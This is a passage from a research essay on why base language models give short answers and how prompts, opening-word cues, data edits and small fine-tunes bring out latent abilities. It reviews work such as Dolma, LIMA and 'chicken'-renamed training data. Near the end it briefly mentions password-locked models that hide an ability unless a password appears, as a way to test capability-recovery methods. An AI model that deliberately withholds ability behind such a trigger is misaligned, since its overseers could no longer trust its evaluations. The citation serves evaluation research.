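In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an open corpus of about three trillion tokens that includes posts from Reddit. Reddit supplies 2.9% of the tokens but 8.6% of the documents. Its documents average about 190 words because the developers removed every comment shorter than 500 characters, or very roughly 85 words. This filter would have removed the nine-word list of energy sources. The developers also removed comments with fewer than three votes.

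To decide how to arrange the comments, Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of the Reddit data. One treated every post and comment as a separate document, another joined the comments of a thread into a dialogue, and the third kept whole threads together. Separate documents gave the best benchmark scores, so the final corpus uses them. A comment in this part of Dolma therefore appears without the question it answers, and a model can learn from it how people write on Reddit but not that a question tends to get a short reply.

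Another filter on Dolma's web pages removes any paragraph that doesn't end in punctuation, which would delete many bare lists. Forum pages in the Common Crawl part can still contain questions followed by brief answers. It matters how many of these answers remain after filtering and whether they still follow their questions.

### Text written by other models

Newer corpora also contain text that language models wrote. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) chose OpenAI's davinci-002 as their most important base model because they could not rule out that more recent ones, such as Llama and Mistral, had been trained on other models' output. They compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first atomic tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout.

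Some developers add such text on purpose. Alibaba reported that it used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data for Qwen2 and also added instruction data. The mid-training mixes of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, contain synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models. Olmo 3's mix also has synthetic questions with short answers. Filtering can have a similar effect without adding any text. The DCLM-fasttext filter, for example, selects human-written pages that look like conversations with GPT-4.

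A recent base model that answers at length by default may therefore be imitating an assistant, so it is a poor test of whether text written by people leads to terse answers. Older base models are better tests. Llama 1's web data, for example, predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

These counts show only that imitation could cause short answers, not that it does. To show that it does, researchers have to change the training text and retrain the model.

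### A search for effective opening words

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, did this for mathematics. They mainly studied Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data, intermediate versions and training recipe.

They began by looking at how the model's answers to MATH-500 problems start. Their prompt ends with a reminder to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:", and the model usually adds a full stop to that sentence before doing anything else. What comes next varies. These are the results for 2,000 answers, four to each problem:

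| After the prompt, the model writes | Share of answers (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A full stop and a blank line | 29 | 71.6 |
| A full stop and a single line break | 56 | 24.8 |
| Something else | 15 | 45.6 |
| All answers | 100 | 41.5 |

After a blank line, the model continues with "Okay" 95% of the time. After a single line break, the most common next words are "Answer" and "Problem". These measurements estimate the weights in the mixture equation, and most of the weight is on the worst kind of opening.

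Easy problems might have both produced blank lines and led to correct answers. But on the 340 problems where the model used both kinds of opening, answers that started with a blank line were still correct 47 percentage points more often than the others. To test the effect directly, Wang and colleagues fixed the opening themselves. If x is the prompt, c the opening and y the rest of the answer, then

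p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to start a certain way, and the second is what it does after that start. Supplying c as a cue removes the first factor and isolates the second.

The search for a good cue had four steps:

1. A program lists 20 openings, of one or two tokens each, that the model is likely to produce on 100 training problems.
2. The model writes 16 answers after each opening to each of 30 training problems.
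3. The program measures how far the final results agree.
4. It keeps the opening with the most agreement and uses it for every question in every test.

The measure of agreement is the entropy of the final results, averaged over the problems:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the different results a

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 answers that end in result a. H is 0 bits if all 16 agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two results. With no cue, H averaged 1.46 bits. The average fell to 0.44 with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", which became the chosen cue. Replacing "Okay" with "Answer" raised it to 2.45.

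Choosing an opening this way is a fair kind of help because the program has no access to the correct results, and a choice among 20 openings can supply at most 4.3 bits of information for all the tests together. The opening "Okay" also contains no mathematics. When Wang and colleagues later tried 500 openings on MATH-500, the best was only 1.1 percentage points better than the one the program had chosen.

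### What the cue brings out

The table gives percentages of correct single answers for Olmo-3-7B and for a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from it.

| Test | No cue | "Okay" cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| AMC 23 (school competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
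| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

The cue nearly doubled most scores without any training. The trained model still scored higher on the two competitions, by about 12 points on AIME. A good opening therefore accounts for most of training's benefit on ordinary problems, but not on the hardest ones.

Without a cue, the base model solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and the cue raised this only to 95.4%. The model could already solve nearly all the problems, and the cue made it much more likely to succeed on a single attempt. Sixteen attempts without a cue don't always reveal how much a model can do, though. SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, solved 54.6% of the GSM8K problems in 16 attempts without a cue and 95.7% with its own best cue, a blank line followed by "The".

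For Qwen3-14B, the chosen opening cue was "Alright" followed by a comma. It raised the MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 86.6%, compared with 86.8% after reinforcement learning. The same cue lowered the score on programming problems from 86.3% to 82.6%, so a cue that helps with one kind of task may not help with another.

Explicit instructions did worse than these short cues. Wang and colleagues also ran GEPA, an automatic method in which another language model proposes openings and learns from graded answers. For Olmo-3-7B, it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully." With this opening, the model scored 67.0% on MATH-500, eleven points lower than with "Okay", even though GEPA used information about which answers were correct. This result came from a single run, and another might have found a better opening.

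### Short and long answers from the same model

Changing the opening also changes the length and style of the answer. These figures are for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500:

| Opening word | Median length in tokens | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 740 | 41.5 |
| "Okay" | 1,488 | 76.9 |
| "To" | 368 | 56.7 |
| "Problem" | 722 | 6.3 |
| "Answer" | 5 | 17.2 |

In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two-thirds of a school, and the task is to find the total number of students. After "Answer", the model wrote the wrong number, 1002, and stopped. After "Okay", it restated the problem, worked through it in 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251. Someone who had seen only the first answer might have concluded that the model could not handle fractions.

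This is the clearest case so far of a terse answer that understates a model's ability. In this task, writing out the steps helps the model reach the result, so the case doesn't show that a longer answer about renewable energy would be better. Accuracy also doesn't simply rise with length, since the answers that began with "To" were half as long as the default ones and more often correct. The answers that began with "Problem" were as long as the default ones but mostly restated the question and listed steps without carrying them out.

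Small differences in layout had large effects. A full stop and a blank line, with no word after them, scored 76.6%, almost the same as the full cue, while a full stop and a single line break scored 26.2%. "Okay" straight after the prompt, with no blank line, scored 74.9%. The model would almost never have started that way by itself, because "Okay" ranked 542nd on average among the possible next tokens.

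To see what kind of text each opening leads towards, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal states while it wrote answers with its states while it read about 12,700 training documents. For each state in an answer, they found the ten most similar document states and noted the source of each document. Compared with answers written without a cue, answers after "Okay" had more matches from synthetic reasoning traces, those after "To" had more from mathematical explanations, and those after "Answer" had more from short question-and-answer documents.

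These internal states are a real model's counterpart to the author types in Andreas's toy network. But similarity is only a correlation, and the result depends on which documents the researchers included. They took about the same number from each group, regardless of its share of the training text. "Problem" also moved the states towards a group of documents about reasoning and gave the worst scores in the table.

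### Is the benefit just extra length?

A longer answer lets a model do more calculation, so "Okay" might help only because it makes answers longer. The average answer grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. These averages are far above the medians because some answers continue to the limit of 31,744 tokens. Without a cue, 12% of answers reached the limit, and they account for about four-fifths of the 4,800-token average.

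Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first looked for openings that led to long answers. Some of these produced answers about twice as long as "Okay" did but scored lower than no opening. They also tried ten random openings, such as a blank line followed by code. All ten made the answers longer on average than no opening did, but their scores ranged from 27% to 47%, mostly close to the score with no opening and far below the 77% for "Okay".

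In the second test, they cut off every answer after a fixed number of tokens and counted it as correct only if the result had already appeared. With limits of 1,000 tokens or more, the answers that began with "Okay" were correct more often than those without a cue, so extra length can't explain the whole benefit.

A majority vote needed nine answers without the cue to match a single answer with it, and used 6.7 times as many tokens.

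The word also helps only when it comes early. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, the model was right 69–71% of the time, compared with 38% without it and 23–30% when the word was inserted at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs. The model's internal states became more like those for reasoning traces wherever the word appeared, but the change lasted only after the early insertions. This fits the mixture account, since one word counts for less after several paragraphs of other evidence. A late "Okay" may also interrupt a solution that was going well.

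### What reinforcement learning changes

If a fixed opening can match reinforcement learning on many problems, the training may work largely by making that opening more common. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B for 300 steps on mathematics problems and compared each model's token predictions with those of its base version. Given the same preceding text, the predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that. The probability of starting with the "Okay" cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and the probability of "Alright" and a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B.

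In another experiment, one version of Olmo-3-7B started an answer and the other finished it, taking over two tokens after the first blank line.

| Start written by | Rest written by | Correct on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1 |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7 |

The last row is strong evidence that the base model could already do the work, because it matched the trained model's accuracy with an opening that was nearly always just "Okay" and a comma. The second row is less informative than it looks. A base model that writes "Answer: 1002" and stops leaves the trained model nothing to continue, so some of those answers were probably already wrong before the switch.

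A much smaller change to the network had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues altered a single matrix in the model's last layer, using ten training problems without their solutions, until the model started with the cue about 95% of the time. Its accuracy came close to that of the base model when given the cue. Ten problems without solutions can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so this is good evidence of a latent capability in the stricter sense.

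Lin and colleagues found that a chat model differs most from its base model near the start of an answer, and these results may explain why so few differences can matter so much. But the results apply only to reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model. Wang and colleagues note that longer, multi-stage post-training may add abilities that no cue can bring out.

### Renaming "okay" to "chicken"

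So far, the evidence shows that "Okay" works but not how it came to work. Ai2's mid-training text for Olmo-3-7B offers an explanation, because 83% of the reasoning traces in it begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the text and repeating the training. They used a published sample of the mid-training text with 10 billion tokens and prepared three versions:

- **The base mix** is the original text.
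- **The rename mix** has "chicken" in place of "okay" everywhere.
- **The redirect mix** is the rename mix with a further change to its short synthetic question-and-answer documents. Where a paragraph in them began with "Question:", it now begins with "Okay" and a comma.

All three training runs started from the same version of the model, at the end of its main pretraining, and used the same document order and random seed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 when each word is placed after a full stop and a blank line. All the scores are lower than before because the models had a tenth of the usual mid-training and a tighter limit on answer length.

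| Opening word | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Training on the rename mix turned "Chicken" from an opening that hurt the model's answers into one as good as "Okay". Asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10 with an answer that starts with "Chicken", the model trained on the base mix invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the rename mix wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. The rename model still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird", so it had learned a second use for the word and kept the ordinary one.

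"Okay" still raised scores after the rename, although it had disappeared from the mid-training text. This fits the two factors above. The edit almost eliminated the first, cutting the probability that the model would write "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about one in two million. It hardly affected the second, what the model does once somebody else supplies the word. The cue had already raised scores at the end of the main pretraining, before the model saw any of the edited text, and that association survived.

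The researchers had to give "Okay" a new meaning to break its link with solving the problem. After that change, when the model started its answer with "Okay", it no longer solved the problem and was right only 0.2% of the time. Given one factoring problem, it asked what the first step would be in solving 2x + 3 = 5x − 4, answered "Subtract 2x from both sides" and stopped. That output is a complete question-and-answer document of 35 tokens. The same model could factor the expression, since it did so correctly when its answer began with "Chicken".

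The redirect is the most useful part of the experiment for the claim about terse answers. The researchers tied a word to short documents and trained the model again. The word then led the model to produce text like that in those documents, which hid an ability that another opening could still bring out.

A second redirect was even more relevant to very short answers. This time the researchers renamed "alright" to "duck". They then replaced "Answer:" with "Alright," in a set of flashcards made from Reddit text, where the label comes before a one-letter answer. Starting with "Alright" gave 37.1% correct after the rename but 6.5% after the redirect, while starting with "Duck" still gave 33.1%. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for this test but not answer length, so we don't know how many of the failures were one-letter answers.

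### Checks on the data edits

The effect also appeared in a longer training run. When the researchers applied the rename to the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training text, "Chicken" scored 76.9% on MATH-500, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage. They also repeated the edits on SmolLM3-3B, with reasoning traces making up 10% of the training tokens. The rename raised "Chicken" from 1.4% to 25.8%, and the redirect lowered "Okay" from 25.9% to 2.4%.

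SmolLM3's traces start with a special tag that marks the start of reasoning. After that tag, "Okay" still worked in the redirected model, with 25.0% correct. The model had therefore learned what follows "Okay" separately for different settings, and the redirect had changed only one of them.

The number of training traces that begin with a word doesn't explain two of the results. Only 13 of nearly 149,000 traces start with "Hmm", yet it worked about as well as "Okay". The model probably associates a family of thoughtful openings with worked solutions, perhaps from its earlier pretraining. Scores without any cue also rose after both edits, from 13.8% to 23.3% and 26.7%. The edited models started more of their answers with a solution, but Wang and colleagues say this doesn't establish why the scores rose.

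### "Think duck duck goose"

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to an instruction in the prompt. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10 billion tokens and trained the model again. They then put either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" at the top of the prompt, without supplying the first words of the answer.

| Instruction | Original text (%) | Edited text (%) |
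|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4 | 16.5 |

After the edit, the nonsense instruction worked at least as well as the sensible one. An instruction can therefore work because of the text it usually appears with, even if its words describe nothing useful. A prompt that asks for a detailed answer may work partly the same way.

This result is weaker than the one for "chicken" because the scores are low and the ordinary instruction also improved by about three points. Some of the ten-point gain for "duck duck goose" may therefore be a general effect of the edit. The ordinary instruction survived because the edit covered only a late part of training, which may also be why "Okay" survived.

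### How far the results extend

The edits are better evidence of cause than the prompt or sampling experiments, because the three models differed only in their training text. But the edited text was unusually uniform. About 120,000 traces in the mid-training data begin with "Okay" and continue in much the same way, while forum comments have no such shared opening. In ordinary web pages, even "Okay" made the model's internal states similar to those for reasoning traces only briefly, and the similarity was almost gone eight tokens later. A casual question probably shifts the weights through many weak signals, which would be harder to edit and might have smaller effects.

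The method also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which gave no recognisable final result in 94% of its answers to the main prompt. No opening the researchers tried raised its MATH-500 score above 2%. With four worked problems in the prompt, it scored 18.7%, and adding cues to that prompt lowered the score to between 15% and 17%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how much reasoning text a model was trained on and how that text is organised. If Llama-3.1-8B's training data contained few long worked solutions, an opening word would have little to elicit.

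Worked problems raised the model's score from 0.5% to 18.7%, so the default score understated its ability, even though the search over openings failed. Such a search can miss an ability that demonstrations bring out. The model may also be much weaker at mathematics than the others, but these tests can't measure how much that lowers its score.

At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, scored 63.3% without a cue. It writes full solutions by default, so there was little for a cue to improve. The best cues added only two or three points, and "Okay" lowered the score slightly.

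### Adding conversation and measuring length

To run the corresponding experiment for everyday questions, researchers would train two models on text that differs only in its share of casual conversation, ask both the same questions, and count the words in each reply that address the question. Wettig and colleagues did part of this when they trained models with about a billion parameters on different mixtures of formats. One mixture, with about a quarter less comment text and nearly six times as many tutorials, raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.4%, so the mix of formats clearly affects accuracy. But the tests didn't measure the length of answers, and neither did Soldaini and colleagues' comparison of the three ways to arrange Reddit threads.

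*An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (2021) measured reply length, although it added conversational data by fine-tuning. The pretrained model's replies averaged 75 words. After fine-tuning on therapy transcripts, its replies were about as long as the therapists'. In one example, the therapist had said "That's great", and the fine-tuned model replied "Wow!", while the pretrained model gave a longer reply that introduced new information.

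This is what we would expect if models imitate their training text. It shows that conversational text can make a model's replies much shorter, but not that the longer replies were better. The pretrained model may have kept writing after answering, in which case part of the change was learning when to stop. Text used in a separate, final round of training probably affects a model more than the same text scattered through pretraining.

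The full experiment would also need to keep the decoding method constant. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reports that beam search tends to make a chatbot's replies shorter than the human messages it was trained on. To counter this, the developers considered blocking the end token until a reply reached a minimum length, or having a second model predict a suitable minimum for each reply. Ordinary sampling would make the effect of the data easier to see.

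## Fine-tuning experiments: how much training a fuller answer takes

Fine-tuning can also make answers fuller. Suppose a base model names five energy sources and stops, but after fine-tuning on a few hundred full answers about cooking, history and law, it explains how geothermal energy works. Those answers contained nothing about geothermal energy, so the facts must have come from pretraining. It is harder to tell where a general skill came from, such as organising facts into an explanation, but the less fine-tuning a change takes, the less likely it is that fine-tuning taught the skill. As with InstructGPT, it is hard to decide what counts as little training.

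### A thousand examples

The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats, among those it has already learned, to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

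To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 of these from websites and wrote or adapted the rest. They excluded terse answers. From Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters. From Reddit they took only creative writing, because jokes there often get more votes than informative comments.

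On 300 new prompts, people rated the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The researchers read 50 answers closely and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are too few to have taught the model much about the topics of those live dialogues.

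However, the study compared five assistants and left out the base model, so it shows how good the final model was but not how much the 1,000 examples had improved it. The examples also contained about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, which is enough to teach a model quite a lot.

### Answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the training further by deleting the questions from LIMA's examples and fine-tuning two base models on the answers alone. They also tried training on complete examples of a single narrow task. A judge model compared the resulting models' answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on all of LIMA, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

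| Training | Llama-2-7B, wins (%) | OLMo-7B, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's answers without the questions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training a model on answers alone can't teach it which answer belongs to which question, yet this worked almost as well as training on questions and answers together. Some answers begin by restating the question, which might have taught the model to match them. When the researchers rewrote those answers, OLMo-7B's win rate stayed at about 43%. Its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining text, so earlier practice at following instructions is also an unlikely explanation.

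The base models could apparently match answers to questions before fine-tuning. For each question, Hewitt and colleagues gave the models two good answers, one to that question and one to a different question. Llama-2-7B assigned the right answer a higher probability in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the version trained on LIMA. On the mixture account, the model could already distinguish which full answer fitted a question, but it gave full answers of any kind too little weight. This is only a modest test of knowledge, because a model can often pick the right answer just by matching the topic.

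The narrow tasks are better evidence that the training did not supply the content. Poems contain almost nothing that would help a model write a recipe, but the model trained on poems answered ordinary requests in ordinary prose. The model trained on mathematics did the same, except that it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. Only the model trained on chess failed, answering almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn.

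Fuller answers were not always correct. All five models were asked how US states got their names, and one falsely explained that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. The training had brought out the form of an explanation, but in this case the model lacked the correct fact.

### Three hand-written rules

If poems and mathematics problems both help, the change they make to the model may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change themselves, with no training. For each possible next token w after the text x, they multiplied two probabilities:

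p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the results sum to one. The second factor comes from a score for each token, and adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 2.7. Three rules set the scores:

1. The score of the end-of-text token rises by 0.06 with every token of the answer. After 50 tokens this multiplies its weight by 20, and after 100 tokens by about 400.
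2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed change. "I", "should" and some formatting symbols become less likely, while list markers, line breaks and the exclamation mark become more likely.
3. Any token that has already appeared in the answer loses 1.5 points.

With these rules, which contain no facts, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about as high as after training on mathematics problems. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others caused.

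The first rule makes answers shorter, so much of the base model's low score came from its failure to stop. The experiment shows that a default set-up can badly understate what a model can do, but the main fault here was overlong answers rather than short ones. Even with the rules, the model described the United States instead of answering the question about state names, and Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three answers they printed really good.

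### Counting the help in bits

It is hard to say whether 1,000 examples are more or less help than three rules or a long prompt such as URIAL. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common unit. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the model for free:

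C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights. P_θ is a program P with access to those weights, and len(P) is its length in bits. The researchers call the result the task's complexity, given the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short program when it can use one.

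Every kind of help becomes part of the program:

- For a prompt, the program stores the text in compressed form. The model itself does the compression, so a token to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and predictable text is almost free.
- For fine-tuning, the program stores compressed training examples and carries out the training itself. It compresses each batch with the model as it stands after the earlier batches, so examples get cheaper as the model learns.
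- For a change to the weights, the program stores the new numbers, usually at 16 bits each.

The program's own code counts too, but standard software libraries do not.

The description length of the training examples is nearly the same sum as Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, except that it doesn't subtract the final loss.

Changes to the weights can take more storage than they seem to. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small adapter to each of several matrices. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, consists of two lists of numbers whose product is added to the matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. Two hundred such adapters would take up more than 3 megabytes.

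Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3-3B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B. For most experiments they used versions from before mid-training, which had not been trained on that stage's synthetic reasoning traces. Without help, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo-3-32B's score to 72.2%. The program was about 1,400 bits longer than the script that runs a model with no help. That is too little space to explain how to solve word problems, so the ability was clearly latent for this model and this score.

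With 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph in a standard image collection, the same model reached 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on this. 151 kilobytes is tiny next to terabytes of pretraining text, but it could still teach the model something. If the model can compress prose to about one bit per character, that is enough space for some 800 answers as long as the full one about renewable energy.

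Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and stored weights among the longest. An evaluator who tries only prompts therefore learns only what the shortest programs can achieve.

### Was the ability simply there?

The other two models needed far longer programs to reach their best scores. Before post-training, Olmo-3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes for its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and about 3 megabytes for its best score on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions. SmolLM3-3B needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach 58.4% on GSM8K. After post-training, SmolLM3-3B reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model.

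These results make it hard to treat an ability as simply present or absent. A program of half a kilobyte brought out most of what Olmo-3-32B could do on GSM8K, so the model already had that ability in any ordinary sense. But a 6.2-gigabyte program is about the size of SmolLM3-3B itself (three billion weights at 16 bits each), so it could simply contain another model that already solves the problems. A claim about latent ability should therefore state how much help the model received as well as its score.

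The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably much too high. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so every length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report is an upper limit. The 6.2-gigabyte program stores all the retrained weights, whereas the compressed training data takes only about 4 megabytes. A program that stored the data and repeated the training might perform about as well.

The short programs after post-training don't show that post-training added little. A post-trained model may need little further help because post-training has already taught it the task. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes of text, including material based on GSM8K's training questions and on the kinds of instruction in IFEval.

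### Gains that continue with more data

LIMA's early results suggested that more examples might not help much. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers did not improve. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that small training sets like LIMA's improve scores on a narrow group of chat tests and don't always help with harder abilities.

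Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with definite answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 15,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Performance P rose with the number of examples D according to

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b differs between models and tasks. If b were 3, for example, eight times as many examples would double the score. The scores kept rising as the researchers added data.

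They also sorted Llama-3-8B's wrong answers into formatting errors and reasoning errors. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 LIMA examples solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, while one fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K examples solved 46.5%. A judge model nevertheless preferred the LIMA model's answers to these problems 84% of the time. Chat-style comparisons can therefore make a training set that is too small look sufficient.

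Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results refute the version in which a few examples bring out everything a model can do. But a score that rises with more training doesn't show whether the model learned new skills or came to use old ones more reliably. On the same test, a one-word cue nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score without any training, so a low starting score is a poor measure of what the model lacked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis must include a target score, since a short program may be enough to reach a good score while an excellent score needs much more information.

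Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues supports latent ability more than they emphasise. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and put each event in the prompt above a question about it. The base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly, even though the prompt contained the answers. A version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions, which contained none of this news, answered 86% correctly. Missing facts therefore don't explain many of the base model's failures. The fine-tuning had shown the model how to state the relevant event before answering, which could be a new skill or a format it already knew.

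A stricter test limits which part of the network may change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain from retraining its final layer, which turns internal states into token probabilities. Retraining that layer was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that retraining only the final layer is a poor way to adapt a model, since it gives neither short programs nor high scores. A failure with that method is weak evidence about what other kinds of help could bring out.

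### What training in reasoning adds

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, examined models trained to write long worked solutions. They wanted to know whether a base model could already carry out the individual steps, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal, and had only to learn when to use them. Their method has three stages:

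1. A small network sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into between 5 and 15 kinds of step.
2. For each kind, the researchers find a direction in the base model's internal states. Adding it makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step.
3. The base model solves new problems while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determines which direction the program adds.

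The base model still writes every token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two reasoning models made from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation from a stronger model.

| Training and test | Base model | With added directions | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
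| Reinforcement learning, MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Distillation, GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| Distillation, MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

The added directions closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 8% for four distilled models. The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, which appears to include a fifth model with both kinds of training. With the reinforcement-learning models, the program changed the base model's internal state at only 5–12% of tokens. Random directions of the same strength made the base model worse, so disturbing its internal state does not by itself explain the gain.

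Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new steps. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distilled models outperform their base models no matter how many attempts both get. The conclusion also fits the experiments in which a fixed opening word worked as well as reinforcement learning on easier problems.

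However, the base model got an unusual amount of help in this experiment. The researchers used the reasoning model's tokens to find the directions, and that model then guided the base model throughout each solution. The result is good evidence that the base model could carry out the steps, but it doesn't show that a prompt could get it to do so. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the method closed 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49–60% on the harder problems, so even reinforcement learning may have added something there.

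Small changes to the weights seem to bring out much of the same ability. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance. These adapters are small compared with a model's full set of weights, though by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' count they could still come to megabytes.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the low figure for distilled models. Distillation may have taught new steps, or the method may have failed to find steps that the base model could already take. Researchers can check a recovery method by testing it on a model in which they have deliberately hidden an ability, because they then know the ability is there. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) cites one such study, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, on "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the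 prompt contains a password.

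## Control tests: telling a longer answer from a better one

A new prompt or some fine-tuning may lengthen an answer only by adding a greeting, repetition or invented facts, and a grader may still prefer the longer answer. In that case, the base model's short answer left out nothing of value, and its default score was fair. This objection applies to several results so far, including URIAL's, whose scores came from a judge model.

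### How much graders favour length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an instruction about length can change a score. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, a version of GPT-4. When the researchers told the baseline model to be as concise as possible, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they asked the same model for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Some of the difference may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information, but we can't tell how much from the score.

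Their correction predicts the judge's choice from three things:

P(win) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / σ) + ψ · γ_x )

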